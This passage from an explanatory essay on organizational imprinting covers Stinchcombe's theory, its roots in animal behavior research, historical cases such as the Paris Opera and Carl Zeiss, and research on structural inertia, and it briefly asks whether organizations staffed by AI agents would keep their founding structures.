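# Organizational imprinting: how firms keep traits from their founding environment, and whether AI-staffed organizations would

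## What is organizational imprinting, and where does the idea come from?

Organizational imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of its environment during a short receptive period, usually its founding, and keeps them after the environment has changed. The idea comes from the sociology of organizations, and scholars trace it to "Social Structure and Organizations", an essay by the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in James March's *Handbook of Organizations* (1965). Stinchcombe had noticed that industries and organizations that began in the same period still resembled one another decades later and differed from those of other periods.

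His broadest evidence came from the American work force. He grouped industries by the era in which they took shape, from trades older than the factory to those of the twentieth century, and compared the occupations of their workers around 1950. Farming, the oldest, still relied largely on owners and their unpaid relatives. Industries that grew up with the early factories relied on wage workers but had comparatively few office staff. In the managerial revolution, around the turn of the twentieth century, firms shifted from owners who ran them to salaried managers with clerks and specialists under them. Industries that began after this shift had more administrative staff, and more of that staff were professionals.

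The comparison is suggestive, but it has two weaknesses. First, newer industries also make different things. An aircraft plant needs engineers in a way that a cotton mill does not, so some of the difference may come from the work itself. Second, comparing many industries at a single date cannot show that any one organization stayed the same. A mill that opened in 1948 was a new organization in an old industry. If it resembled the mills of the 1820s, that was because it had copied them or faced the same task, not because it had been founded then.

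Stinchcombe's case of the college fraternities partly escapes the first of these problems, because fraternities all do much the same thing. The national men's fraternities at American colleges began in three waves. The first came in the 1840s, mostly at northern colleges, and the second in the South just after the Civil War. Sigma Chi's *History of Fraternities*, a page on a fraternity chapter's website, lists six founded in Virginia between 1865 and 1869: Alpha Tau Omega (1865), Kappa Sigma Kappa (1867) and Sigma Nu (1869) at the Virginia Military Institute, the Kappa Alpha Order (1865) at Washington and Lee University, and Pi Kappa Alpha (1868) and Kappa Sigma (1869) at the University of Virginia. According to the page, conditions in the South were so uncertain that most northern fraternities did not return at once, so students set up new ones. The last wave, from about 1900 to 1920, included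 many fraternities for students whom the older ones excluded, among them Alpha Phi Alpha for Black students (1906) and Sigma Alpha Mu for Jewish students (1909).

The waves mattered to Stinchcombe because the fraternities founded in each one kept a distinct character long afterward. Here too, another explanation has to be ruled out. A southern fraternity with most of its chapters in the South keeps recruiting southern students, and its character may come entirely from them rather than from the conditions of 1865.

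### Stinchcombe's argument

*Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000, a reprint of the essay) uses its two main terms broadly. "Social structure" covers any stable characteristic of the society outside the organization, including its groups, laws, institutions and population. An "organization" is a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. Armies and political parties qualify. Families do not, because they serve many purposes at once, and neither does a single candidate's campaign committee, because it is temporary.

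Stinchcombe's explanation of the pattern starts from the idea that what people can organize in any period is limited by their social technology, his term for workable ways of getting people to do things together. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), a shorter version from his selected papers, illustrates this with the urban building trades. Their system of specialized craftsmen, specialized subcontractors, craft unions and contracts between builder and customer took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. It needed fairly dense settlement, craft training in guild-like bodies instead of the family, contracts that courts would enforce, and wage workers free to move from job to job. Agrarian societies normally lack these conditions.

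Once the conditions exist, Stinchcombe argues, a whole class of purposes becomes attainable at once, so people found many organizations of the newly possible kind within a short time. This produces the spurts. The basic structure then stays fairly stable, partly because it works and partly because of tradition and vested interest. (Each of these reasons for persistence raises difficulties, discussed later.) The date of the spurt should therefore predict the present structure of organizations of that type, which is the correlation Stinchcombe found.

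A period limits what founders can build and supplies them with materials, but founders still differ within those limits. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a podcast episode on the essay, rightly stresses that the model is not deterministic. An old structure can also still be a good one. Stinchcombe thought the craft form had lasted in building partly because it suits the problems of building. This makes imprinting harder to detect than it would be if imprints were always defects.

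Imprinting was only one topic of Stinchcombe's essay, which also covered the liability of newness (the higher risk of failure that new kinds of organization run) and how organizations affect the standing of social classes. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg points out that later writers cite the essay for founding effects and the liability of newness, although it opens by asking what gives people the incentive and the capacity to create new organizations. This selective reading has hurt understanding of the imprinting hypothesis. Victoria Johnson (2007), in *What is organizational imprinting?*, judged that it "is frequently cited but remains little understood". The hypothesis is hard to understand partly because it combines two claims, either of which can fail separately: that the environment at the founding shapes an organization, and that the organization then keeps reproducing what it took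 in.

### Where the word comes from

The term comes from the study of animal behavior. In 1873 the British biologist Douglas Spalding reported that chicks reacted to him differently depending on their age when they first saw him. He hooded them as they hatched, before they could see. Those he unhooded within two or three days ran after him as though he were the hen, while those he kept hooded until they were nearly four days old fled from him in terror.

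Early in the twentieth century, Oskar Heinroth, a zoologist at the Berlin Aquarium, saw something similar in greylag goslings, which attached themselves to people if people were the first creatures they met. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who learned from Heinroth, made it famous in the 1930s. He called it *Prägung*, the German word for stamping a coin, which became "imprinting" in English. Lorenz held that the learning could happen only within a fixed critical period and could not be undone. Later experimenters managed to extend the period and sometimes to change the attachment, and many ethologists came to prefer the milder term "sensitive period", which organizational researchers also use.

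Stinchcombe did not use the word "imprinting", as Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik observe in *Imprinting* (2013), their review of the research. Other scholars later applied it to his argument. The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Imprinting*, an entry by Stephen Mezias (2016), nonetheless dates the word's arrival in organization theory to Stinchcombe's 1965 essay and implies that he took the idea from biology. The comparison with animals suggests things that Stinchcombe never claimed. A chick has a single receptive period, set by its biology, whereas an organization is receptive while its arrangements are unsettled, which can happen again, for instance in a merger. Stinchcombe also did not claim that the mark is permanent. He wrote that organizational forms tend to remain relatively stable, a much weaker claim than Lorenz's that imprinting is irreversible.

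### A definition in three parts

Most researchers now use Marquis and Tilcsik's three-part definition of organizational imprinting. An organization goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it comes to reflect prominent features of its environment, and those features persist even after the environment changes in important ways. Each of these lasting features is called an imprint.

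An invented example helps show why all three parts are needed. Suppose an insurance company opens in 1925, when every claim is a paper file that only one clerk can work on at a time. The founders create a department for each stage of processing a file, so registry, assessment, payment and archive each have their own head. By 2000 every claim is in a database, and one employee could handle it from start to finish. The company still has four departments with four heads, and this structure is an imprint.

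Without a sensitive period, the company might have had no particular structure in 1925 and reached the four departments through small adjustments over sixty years. That final structure would still be a product of history, but knowing when the company began would not help predict it, so a theory of founding would not apply.

An imprint must also reflect the founding environment. If the company had four departments because the founder had four sons who each wanted to run something, the structure would date from the founding and would have lasted, but it would reflect nothing about 1925. Researchers often apply this condition loosely. Many treat a founder's convictions about how to run a firm as a source of imprints, reasonably, because founders pick up their convictions from the world around them, though it is harder to justify including a structure based on the number of the founder's sons.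 In the rest of this discussion, founding conditions therefore include founders' choices as well as the economic, technical, legal and cultural circumstances in which they made them.

Persistence is the part that most often goes untested. If the company had merged its departments as soon as the computers came, the conditions of 1925 would have shaped it for a time but left no imprint. If claims were still on paper, the four departments would still exist, but they would also still fit the work, and nobody could tell whether the company kept them out of inertia or would choose them again today. So a study of imprinting has to show both that the environment changed and that the trait stayed. Stinchcombe's own examples are better evidence of differences between periods than of traits persisting after the environment changed.

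### How imprinting differs from path dependence and cohort effects

Writers often confuse imprinting with two related ideas that also connect the present to the past. The first is path dependence, in which small, often accidental events lead to lock-in through positive feedback over a long sequence. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David popularized as a case of path dependence in 1985. Once a few early typewriters had that layout, typists learned it, offices bought the machines that typists could use, and schools taught the layout that offices had. Economists still dispute whether a better keyboard lost out as a result, but few deny that each step made the next one more likely. Home video formats followed the same pattern. Sony's Betamax reached the market in 1975, about a year before its rival VHS, but VHS gained a lead among buyers. Rental shops then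 stocked more VHS tapes, and the larger choice of tapes brought in more buyers, until Betamax had almost no market left.

One difference is that an imprint forms in a short window, while a path-dependent outcome builds up over a long series of events and could still turn out otherwise for much of that time.

The causes also differ in size. In path dependence, a small accident can have a very large consequence, and if history ran again, Betamax might beat VHS. In imprinting, the founding environment is a strong force. If builders in medieval towns started over under the same laws and guilds, one would expect the craft form again. Knowing the starting conditions therefore helps much more in predicting an imprint than in predicting the winner of a format war.

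Path dependence needs positive feedback to keep a trait in place, with each adopter giving the next one more reason to adopt. An imprint may last without it. The insurer's four departments do not become more useful over time or as other insurers copy them. They may last because the department heads want to keep their jobs, or because nobody has reconsidered the structure since 1925.

Finally, path dependence in these examples occurs across a whole market, so no single typist could have displaced QWERTY by switching keyboards. Imprints are more puzzling because each is a trait of a particular organization, whose board could in principle remove it. The two processes can still combine, since feedback may later reinforce a structure adopted at the founding, for example when employees develop skills that are useful only within it.

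A cohort effect is any similarity among organizations founded at the same time, whatever its cause. Imprinting is one possible cause. Organizations in a cohort may also resemble each other because organizations of the same age tend to be alike, because they went through the same later events, such as a recession in their tenth year, or because the ones that were different closed. A similarity that comes from the founding counts as a cohort effect even if it lasts only two years, but it is an imprint only if it outlasts a change in conditions.

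Imprinting can also occur with little cohort effect, because it need not make firms founded at the same time alike. Two firms that open in the same year, one in a port and the other in a mining town, may take on quite different traits and keep them.

The problem of age is worse than it looks, and simple algebra shows why. Let *A* be an organization's age, *C* the year of its founding and *T* the year in which a researcher observes it, so that *T* = *A* + *C*. Suppose that some trait depends on all three in a straight-line fashion:

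trait = α*A* + β*T* + γ*C*

Adding any number *k* to α and γ and subtracting *k* from β changes the predicted trait by *k*(*A* − *T* + *C*), which is always zero. So infinitely many accounts, some with a large founding effect and some with none, fit the data equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Data from a single year, as in Stinchcombe's comparison of industries, cannot separate age from founding date either, because the older industry is always the one that began earlier.

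Spurts of the kind that Stinchcombe described help researchers separate the effects of founding from those of aging. Aging is gradual, so if associations founded in 1864 differ sharply from those founded in 1866, the two-year difference in age can hardly be the reason, and something about the founding probably is. Spurts do not rule out selective closure, though, and they do not show whether the trait would survive a change in the environment.

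### Industries, organizations, jobs and people

Researchers have looked for imprints at several levels. Stinchcombe's own evidence concerned industries and types of organization, where new members take on a form that arose in an earlier era. A single organization also keeps traits from its own founding. A job can carry an imprint when its first holder shapes what everyone expects of later holders. Individuals can keep habits from the place where they began their careers long after they have moved elsewhere.

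Evidence about imprinting at one level, such as an industry, does not always apply at another, such as a single firm. For example, new construction firms adopt an old craft form. This is evidence of imitation and training across the industry, but it does not show whether any given firm would keep a form of its own. The rest of the discussion focuses mainly on organizations and covers industries and individuals where they help explain what an organization does.

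All of these cases involve people, such as the sons who want departments, the heads who defend them, and the new employees who learn how things are done. The same question now arises for AI-staffed organizations, in which AI agents do most of the work and hold most of the roles. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and acts over many steps.

In such an organization, developers or a regulator would impose the first structure, deciding for instance which agent may approve a payment and which agent checks another's work. Stinchcombe's definition excludes agents that a company assembles for one task and then shuts down, because their structure, like the campaign committee's, has no time to outlive the conditions it was designed for. An AI-staffed organization that ran continuously for years would fit the definition much better. Would it keep its first structure once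 the conditions its developers had in mind changed, as the conditions of 1925 did for the insurer?

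## How does a founding environment get into an organization?

A new organization has almost no resources of its own, so its founders have to get money, staff and permission to operate from outsiders. The founding environment enters through what those outsiders demand and what they bring with them. Researchers have studied this process less than its results. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, a working paper from Ca' Foscari University in Venice, complain that writers on strategy and entrepreneurship usually assume that imprinting happens without explaining it.

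The invented insurer of 1925 illustrates how this might happen. Its founders need capital, a license and clerks. Bankers cannot know whether the new company will succeed, so they compare it with insurers they already trust, which have a department for each stage of a claim. The licensing official makes much the same comparison. Most of the clerks come from older insurers and already know how to work in such departments. A founder can still choose to have one clerk handle each claim from start to finish, but she will face harder questions from the bankers and spend longer training her staff.

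Founders still have some choice in what they take from their environment. A founder could copy her filing system from a government office and her pay scale from a bank, and ignore everything else about both. Because she leaves out far more than she uses, an account of imprinting has to explain why she chose these elements as well as why they were available.

Her choices then become roles, rules and routines. Once she appoints a head of assessment, the company has a post that somebody will fill after he retires. She writes instructions for each department, prints forms to match, and has experienced clerks train new ones. By then the structure no longer depends on the bankers who liked it, and changing it would mean taking people's jobs away. This helps explain why the founding is a sensitive period. Before there are department heads, the founder can try another arrangement without demoting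 anyone.

### The Paris Opera

Johnson looked for this process in the founding of the Paris Opera in 1669. Its founder, Pierre Perrin, was a poet who had supplied works for the singers of Louis XIV's chapel. He wanted to put on opera in French for a paying public. Opera was then an Italian art, and France had no public company that performed it in French.

Perrin had several models to draw on. Venice had had opera houses open to paying audiences since 1637. In Paris, companies of actors sold tickets and shared the takings. The French crown had also set up academies for painting, dance and the sciences, in which recognized experts worked under the king's patronage. An opera company was much more like an acting company than an academy of sciences.

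Perrin nevertheless asked for an academy. In the royal grant, translated in the Paris Opera's *Birth of the Opera Academy*, Louis XIV set out Perrin's case and agreed to it. Perrin had told him that the Italians had founded academies to perform operas, where noblemen sang beside the best musicians of the pope and the princes, and that cities and courts in Germany and England had copied them. He said the people who funded the performances recovered their money from admission charges. He added that French opera would entertain the king and his public and teach the king's subjects to make better music.

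The proposal took a form familiar to the king and his minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who signed the grant with him, because they were already using academies to bring learning and the arts under royal patronage. The ticket money would have reassured them that the crown need not pay. On 28 June 1669 the king allowed Perrin to found an academy in Paris and in other cities, with as many members as he wanted, to sing operas in French verse "similar to those of Italy". The permission ran for twelve years, according to the Paris Opera. *Monopole de l'art, art du monopole*, an article on the academy's position before the Revolution, explains that it also came to hold the exclusive right to perform ballets and musical works anywhere in the country.

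The grant largely repeats Perrin's own terms, so it is hard to tell what the state required from what he wanted. He may have asked for an academy because he admired the Italian ones, or because he guessed that Colbert would approve one. Either way, the crown decided who could perform opera, so Perrin had good reason to propose a form it liked.

The outcome combined a monopolistic royal academy with a public theatre, according to Vick's (2009) review of Johnson's later book, *Backstage at the Revolution*. Perrin took the title and royal standing of an academy and the box office of a theatre. He left out the academies' learned meetings. He also left out the actors' custom of running a company jointly, since the privilege belonged to him alone.

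Perrin set up his academy in a former tennis court in 1670 and opened in March 1671 with *Pomone*, an opera he had written with the composer Robert Cambert. He then quarreled with his associates, went to prison for debt, and in March 1672 gave up his royal privilege to Jean-Baptiste Lully, a court composer. Lully's company took the name Royal Academy of Music and kept the combination of royal monopoly and public theatre. Perrin managed the Opera only briefly, so his influence must have come from the form he had chosen and the king had approved, which another man could take over.

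Johnson's book follows the Opera into the French Revolution, which it survived even though hardly any institution better represented the luxury and privilege that the revolutionaries condemned (Ravel, 2010, *Review of Backstage at the Revolution*). The city government of Paris took the Opera over from the king's household in February 1790 and tried to reorganize it for the glory of the new regime. In the spring of 1794, at the height of the Terror, Robespierre and the Committee of Public Safety approved its move to a better site in central Paris. The revolutionaries abolished its monopoly and tried both municipal and private management, but they also gave it special subsidies. According to Johnson, they could not imagine Paris without the Opera or the Opera without its splendor, and this idea of it went back to Perrin's founding.

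The Paris Opera case is better evidence of how founding traits got into the organization than of why they stayed. The Opera lost its monopoly in the Revolution, and Napoleon, who wanted a magnificent opera for his own purposes, restored most of its old privileges in 1804. Its splendor did last, but Vick wonders whether the revolutionaries were transferring the crown's cultural glories to the nation, as they did with the Louvre. If so, much of the reason the splendor lasted lies in the 1790s. Johnson could reply that the revolutionaries would hardly have wanted the Opera for the nation if its founding had not made it a royal showpiece.

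The Opera's longest-lived trait is its tie to the state. Agid and Tarondeau (2008), in *Gouvernance et performances*, find that this tie has been close since 1669, under royal, imperial and national governance, although the Opera did best when it loosened and managers had more freedom. They also name a modern cause, Baumol's law. Wages in the performing arts have to keep up with wages elsewhere, but an opera still needs about as many singers and hours as it did in 1700, so costs tend to outgrow ticket sales. A large opera house founded last year would probably need public money too. Later conditions made Perrin's original plan, in which the audience repaid the backers, the hardest part of the founding design to keep.

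### How choices became roles and routines at Zeiss

The records of the German optical instrument firm Carl Zeiss show in more detail how a founder's choices become structure. Research on Silicon Valley firms made "blueprint" the usual word for a founder's model of how to choose employees, keep them attached to the firm and control them. Researchers also use the word for a model of how to do the work itself, and Zeiss had two of these when he opened his workshop in Jena in 1846. He wanted to manufacture with great precision and to design microscopes by scientific calculation, while other makers relied on trial and error.

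Zeiss could enforce precision himself. He walked the shop floor, inspected the products and punished careless work. The second aim had to wait, because nobody yet knew how to calculate a microscope lens. In 1850 he asked a local mathematician to work out a method, but the man died four years later without finding one. In 1865 he approached Ernst Abbe, who taught physics at the University of Jena. Abbe joined the firm the next year and by 1872 had a theory he could use to design lenses.

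At the optics firm Carl Zeiss, each worker originally made a whole instrument. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, and Zeiss and his partner Ernst Abbe had to divide the work. They separated design from manufacture, rather than dividing the work by product or customer, and within design they separated calculation from technical drawing. Abbe did all the calculations and drawings himself at first. He then brought in other calculators, beginning with Paul Riedel in 1879, and from the mid-1880s he grouped the specialists into separate units. When later managers divided the work again, they subdivided the existing jobs. After the Second World War, for example, the head of development added assistants to register and copy drawings.

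The managers' broad jobs followed from how Abbe happened to work, and neither of the two blueprints called for them. Founders may therefore leave imprints they never intended. Abbe calculated lenses, reorganized manufacturing and took new products to market, and he refused to have a layer of managers between himself and the details. His successors on the management board also held broad jobs without clear limits. By 1910 the firm expected its department heads to be scientists who could also manage manufacturing and marketing. From 1919 to 1940, board members contributed to 27 percent of the firm's patents.

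Zeiss and Abbe also taught employees their methods and set an example by inspecting products in person. Later, in 1891, Abbe transferred ownership of the firm to a foundation, whose statutes put some of his principles in writing. Bryant (2014) describes how, in new ventures, repeated feedback makes the founding team's shared outlook part of the organization's culture and turns the founders' values into norms of behavior. The Zeiss records are more useful than this general account because they show which decisions and lessons had this effect. They don't show how often this happens, since researchers chose Zeiss partly because its traits had lasted so conspicuously.

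### Does the environment do the stamping, or the founder?

Perrin and Zeiss both seem to have shaped their organizations by choice, but studies of many organizations can show the influence of the period when each was founded. *Environmental constraints and organisational structure* (Kimberly, 1975) compared sheltered workshops, which employ disabled people in protected conditions, in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. A workshop's orientation followed the social philosophy that prevailed when it opened. Older workshops leaned toward production and existed mainly to give disabled people steady work, while newer ones leaned toward rehabilitation, which meant preparing people for ordinary jobs.

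The new thinking could shape these workshops even if their founders had no interest in philosophy, because federal funding came with it. The State of Minnesota's *Real Work*, a history of employment for disabled people, describes two changes in federal law. In 1943 Congress extended rehabilitation services to people with intellectual or emotional disabilities, and in 1954 it began to fund the construction of rehabilitation facilities. Someone who opened a workshop in 1955 could therefore seek rehabilitation funds that did not exist in 1925. Many founders, most of whom did not know one another, then made similar choices.

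The workshops, like the college fraternities, all did much the same kind of work, but comparing old ones with new ones doesn't solve the problem of age. The workshops may also have served different people. One that opened for blind workers in the 1920s may have kept serving them, while one that opened in the 1950s may have taken people with intellectual disabilities, for whom the staff thought training more urgent. The lasting trait would then be the choice of clients, and the orientation would result from it.

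Some accounts of imprinting attribute it almost entirely to the environment. Organizational ecologists, who study how populations of organizations grow and die out, link founding conditions to later rates of survival and change, but pay little attention to what founders do in between. Johnson objected that this treats founders as passive conduits. In her account, as Favero and colleagues summarize it, the founder creatively selects and combines elements of the environment, while powerful outsiders help or obstruct. Favero and colleagues also criticize the metaphor of a stamp, because it makes a historical process look automatic. They add that founders have to defend their view of the business against colleagues who see it differently, and that both sides reinterpret the firm's past to support their case.

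Founders' ideas are themselves shaped by their environment. Perrin, for example, would probably not have proposed an academy to a king who had none. Roy Suddaby and colleagues, as reported by Favero and colleagues, tried to reconcile the influence of founders with that of their environment by contrasting imprinting with reflexivity, a founder's ability to see the constraints of existing arrangements and recombine those arrangements into something new. They argue that both occur, because shared ideas become embedded over time and people who are less influenced by them occasionally overcome them. This is probably true, but it does not help predict when a founder will follow the prevailing model and when she will break with it.

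The historians Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken raised a different objection to Johnson's account, arguing that she applied modern notions such as "stakeholder power" to seventeenth-century France, where their meaning is doubtful. The criticism does not change the sequence of events, since Perrin needed the king's signature whatever one calls the relationship. But it does matter for judging how freely he chose, because a modern founder whom one investor turns down can go to another, perhaps with the same plan, while Perrin could ask only the king.

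A better test would compare founders who started the same kind of organization in the same place and at about the same time. Their organizations should be alike if the environment matters more, and should differ in ways that follow from the founders' earlier experience if founders' choices matter more. Zeiss provides a little evidence for founders' choices, since other instrument makers of the period faced much the same market, and some of them advertised that their microscopes were not built like those from Jena. The workshops are evidence for the environment, because no individual founder's taste can explain a trend across three states. Together, the cases suggest that the environment, above all whoever controls money and permission, narrows the range of workable designs, and that founders choose within it. Their choices should matter most where several designs could get support.

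### Later sensitive periods

According to Marquis and Tilcsik, the founding is only one of several transitions in which an organization can take on imprints. When two insurers merge, for example, they have to settle on one way of handling claims, and employees' jobs are insecure for some months. A stock market listing is more like the founding. The company again needs money from strangers, who compare it with companies they know, and the exchange usually requires audited accounts and independent directors.

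The reorganization of Zeiss under Abbe is good evidence that a firm can be imprinted after its founding. It began 26 years after the firm opened, and the specialist jobs and units it created proved far more durable than the founding craft system they replaced. This argument carries some risk of circularity, because researchers can call almost any period sensitive after seeing that a lot changed in it. To avoid this, they need transitions that they can date without looking at the result.

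At the end of the Second World War, the optical firm Zeiss lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees. Jena, where it was based, was about to pass into the Soviet occupation zone, so the American army took 77 of the firm's most important staff west, where they built a new firm. They had a new site, a new economy and none of the old paperwork, yet they recreated much of the old structure. Department heads were responsible for research, product planning, development and sales, as they had been in Jena before the war. The people in charge had brought their idea of a proper optical firm with them. A transition gives an organization the chance to take on new traits, but it may not do so if the same people make the decisions.

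The evidence on stock market listings that Favero and colleagues review mostly concerns whether founding traits survive the listing. Christine Beckman and Diane Burton found that firms that began with a more complex functional structure, meaning separate jobs for work such as finance and marketing, went on to develop more complete ones, and that experienced founders attracted experienced executives. Teresa Nelson found that founders had more influence after a listing if they stayed on as chief executive, which suggests that a listing reduces the founder's influence when someone else takes over. Neither study shows that conditions at the time of listing have a lasting effect of their own. To show that, researchers would have to compare firms that were founded in the same year but listed in different years, and check whether the differences outlasted the market conditions in which they arose.

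The claim about mergers has even less evidence behind it. Favero and colleagues noted in 2016 that few researchers had examined how organizations take on new imprints after their founding. A new imprint does not necessarily erase the old one. After 1790 the Paris Opera was under new control and had new subsidies, but its audiences still expected the sets and costumes of a royal academy.

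## Why would a structure outlive the conditions that produced it?

Stinchcombe suggested three reasons why an organization might keep its original structure after conditions have changed. The structure may still be the most efficient one for its purpose. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it. Or competition may be so weak that the organization can survive with a structure worse than the alternatives. He did not test these reasons against one another, although each implies something different about what would end the structure.

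### Structures that still work

A structure that lasts only because it is efficient should disappear once new technology or new customers make another one clearly better. But a firm may also keep a structure that nobody would choose afresh, because replacing it would cost too much. Suppose that in 2000 the invented insurer handles 100,000 claims a year at $12 each, and having one clerk handle each claim from start to finish would cut the cost to $9. The change would save $300,000 a year. If software, retraining and severance pay cost $2 million, the insurer would need almost seven years to recover the money. A board that expected its technology to change again in five years could sensibly keep the four departments, while a new insurer, with nothing to replace, would not create them.

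According to *Organizational Ecology*, an overview of the field, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman listed past investment in assets and decision makers' limited information among the forces that make it hard for organizations to change in their 1977 theory. For example, an insurer that has always split claims among four departments has no cost figures for any other arrangement, so its board may not know that it is overpaying.

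Neither kind of protection should last forever. Old equipment wears out, and the clerks who would have needed severance pay retire. The board can learn what it has been missing from a competitor's prices or a manager hired from elsewhere. If the insurer then buys a new computer system and sets it up for the same four departments, its past investments no longer explain the structure well.

### Protection from inside the organization

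Stinchcombe's second reason covers several forces that can act separately. The department heads have a vested interest in keeping their posts. The clerks may simply be used to the arrangement. Over the years, people may also develop an ideology, a set of beliefs that justifies the structure, for instance that keeping assessment apart from payment prevents fraud. A belief like this can persuade people who gain nothing from the arrangement, and it is harder to dislodge if it is partly true.

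Warren Boeker tested the role of power in "Strategic Change: The Effects of Founding and History" (1989), a study of American semiconductor firms. A firm's strategy affects which of its people matter most. A firm that tries to be first with new chips depends on its research engineers, while one that sells established chips cheaply depends on its factory managers. Boeker found that a firm's first strategy lasted longer where the distribution of power inside the firm favored it.

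This finding is hard to explain by efficiency alone, since firms in one industry face broadly similar technology and customers. But power may also follow success. If the engineers' strategy makes money, they will gain influence and the firm will have good reason to keep it. To tell whether power or success sustains a strategy, researchers would need to know whether powerful groups keep it going when it is doing badly.

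*Why Are Firms Rigid*, a study of hedge funds, comes closer to this. It found that younger funds performed better than older ones both before and after the launch of a new fund. It concluded that older funds were rigid mainly because internal politics influenced which projects they chose, and less because of the cost of making changes or constraints from outside partners. This inference is reasonable, because an older firm held back only by the expense of launching would wait for unusually good ideas, and its launches should then do well. Disappointing results fit better with a firm in which a senior person's standing decides which idea goes ahead. However, older funds may also do worse because they manage more money, and many profitable trades are too small to absorb it.

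Vested interests should weaken when the people who hold them leave or lose control. The insurer could wait for the head of registry to retire and then decline to replace him. A new owner could act faster, because she owes the department heads nothing. At Zeiss, however, the same managers stayed in charge in 1945.

### Weak competition

An organization without serious rivals can keep a wasteful structure for a long time. The Paris Opera had a legal monopoly for more than a century before the Revolution, and a university with a large endowment can run at a cost that would bankrupt a manufacturer. Stinchcombe argued that such organizations don't have to be better than the alternatives to survive.

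Weak competition cannot explain persistence by itself, because it removes a penalty for needless change as well as a penalty for keeping an old structure. A monopoly could reorganize every year for no good reason and still survive. Weak competition therefore matters mainly where someone already wants to keep the structure, or where nobody thinks about it. Its protection should end when rivals enter the market or a subsidy stops.

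This implies that stronger competition ought to clear outdated structures away. Hannan and Freeman came close to the opposite conclusion.

### Structural inertia

In "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977), Hannan and Freeman argued that organizations seldom succeed at radical change when their environment threatens them, and that populations of organizations change mostly because old ones close and new ones open. In "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984), they tried to explain why so many organizations resist change, a tendency they called structural inertia.

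Their argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and employees often care less about getting the best possible result than about getting what the organization promised, and that they want it to be able to explain how it made its decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, illustrate this with Eastern Airlines' shuttle service, which guaranteed every passenger a seat. On June 12, 1961, Eastern sent out an extra aircraft for a single passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it. Patients similarly want licensed doctors who follow accepted procedures, even though no procedure guarantees a cure.

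An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it does much the same thing from day to day. This requires stable roles, standard routines and agreed goals, but these also make it hard to change, because people learn the routines, come to value them and acquire an interest in keeping them. Hannan and Freeman concluded that competition tends to remove unreliable organizations and so leaves behind the ones that resist change. This can happen even if nobody prefers inertia, because customers reward the reliability that comes with it.

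The argument applies to what Hannan and Freeman called the core of an organization: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy, including the kinds of customers it serves. The periphery, which includes joint ventures and shared directors, is easier to change. Hannan and Freeman expected changes to the core to raise the risk of failure. During a reorganization, an established firm temporarily has some of the weaknesses of a new one. People have to learn new roles, old routines stop working before new ones are ready, and customers who valued reliability may leave.

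Hannan and Freeman defined inertia as high when an organization changes its core much more slowly than its environment changes. An organization that reorganizes every twenty years has little inertia if its market changes every fifty years, and a great deal if its market changes every five. They also expected inertia to grow with size, and with age, as roles and routines settle. This fits the evidence that young organizations fail more often, since less settled organizations should be less reliable. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, point out another possible explanation. If some organizations are weak from the start, they will close early, and the failure rate of the rest will fall with age even if no organization becomes more reliable. They report that Hannan still found lower failure rates at greater age after he allowed for unmeasured differences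 of this kind.

### Is changing the core really dangerous?

Kelly and Amburgey tested both halves of the theory on American airlines, using records of 136 carriers from 1962 to 1985. On October 24, 1978, Congress deregulated the industry, ending four decades in which the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled prices and decided which airlines could enter or leave the market. The researchers counted an airline as changing its core when it switched between carrying one type of load, such as passengers, and carrying several, or when it diversified into other businesses or sold them off.

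Older airlines were less likely to make some of these changes, as Hannan and Freeman had expected. But airlines that changed were no more likely to fail than those that did not. Of the characteristics Kelly and Amburgey examined, only size clearly mattered to survival, with larger airlines failing less often.

Three of the four kinds of change were also less likely after deregulation in 1978 than before. When the researchers took account of each airline's earlier changes, the two corporate kinds, diversifying and selling off businesses, were still less likely. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory, because they take the theory to imply that a changed environment should prompt more organizational change. That reading is debatable, since an airline that carries on as before after its market has been transformed looks like a good example of inertia.

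The finding about failure is a more serious problem for Hannan and Freeman, but the measure of change may be at fault. Airlines reported their loads every month, so a carrier that took on cargo for a season and then dropped it would count as having changed its core twice. Airlines with many changes in one direction also tended to have many in the other, as we would expect if some were repeatedly entering and leaving a line of business. The measure would also miss the airlines' reorganization of their routes around central hubs, perhaps their best-known response to deregulation. Finally, the four kinds of change together produced 89 events, only ten of which were sales of subsidiaries, and these are too few to rule out a real danger.

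The earlier studies that Kelly and Amburgey review had mixed results. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker followed voluntary organizations in Toronto and found that those that changed their sponsors or service area were more likely to fail, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. Heather Haveman examined eight core changes among savings and loan associations in California and found that three raised the risk of failure. Studies of Toronto's voluntary organizations and day care centers found that older ones were more likely to change their core, the reverse of what Hannan and Freeman expected. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that these types of organization were so new that even the oldest had not had much time to settle.

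Part of the trouble is probably that researchers have treated very different changes as alike. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) argue that the danger of a change depends on how significant it is for the organization's design and culture, and on how long it takes. A change in one department often forces others to change. If the insurer merges registry with assessment, for example, payment will need new forms and the archive a new filing system, and while staff sort these out they are not settling claims. Hannan and colleagues derived these results from formal assumptions, not data, but the results help explain why a new sponsor might harm an organization and a new statement of goals might not. Research on founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley, which the next section covers, has produced stronger evidence that changing a firm's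 basic model is dangerous.

Managers may avoid changing the core because they believe it is dangerous, even if it is less dangerous than Hannan and Freeman thought. Experience may also shape which changes they consider. Kelly and Amburgey found that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, and generally less likely to make other kinds, a pattern they describe as momentum. An organization may therefore keep a habit of changing in a particular way, rather than a fixed structure. But some airlines may always have suited certain moves better than others, in which case the first move did not cause the second.

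### Institutionalization

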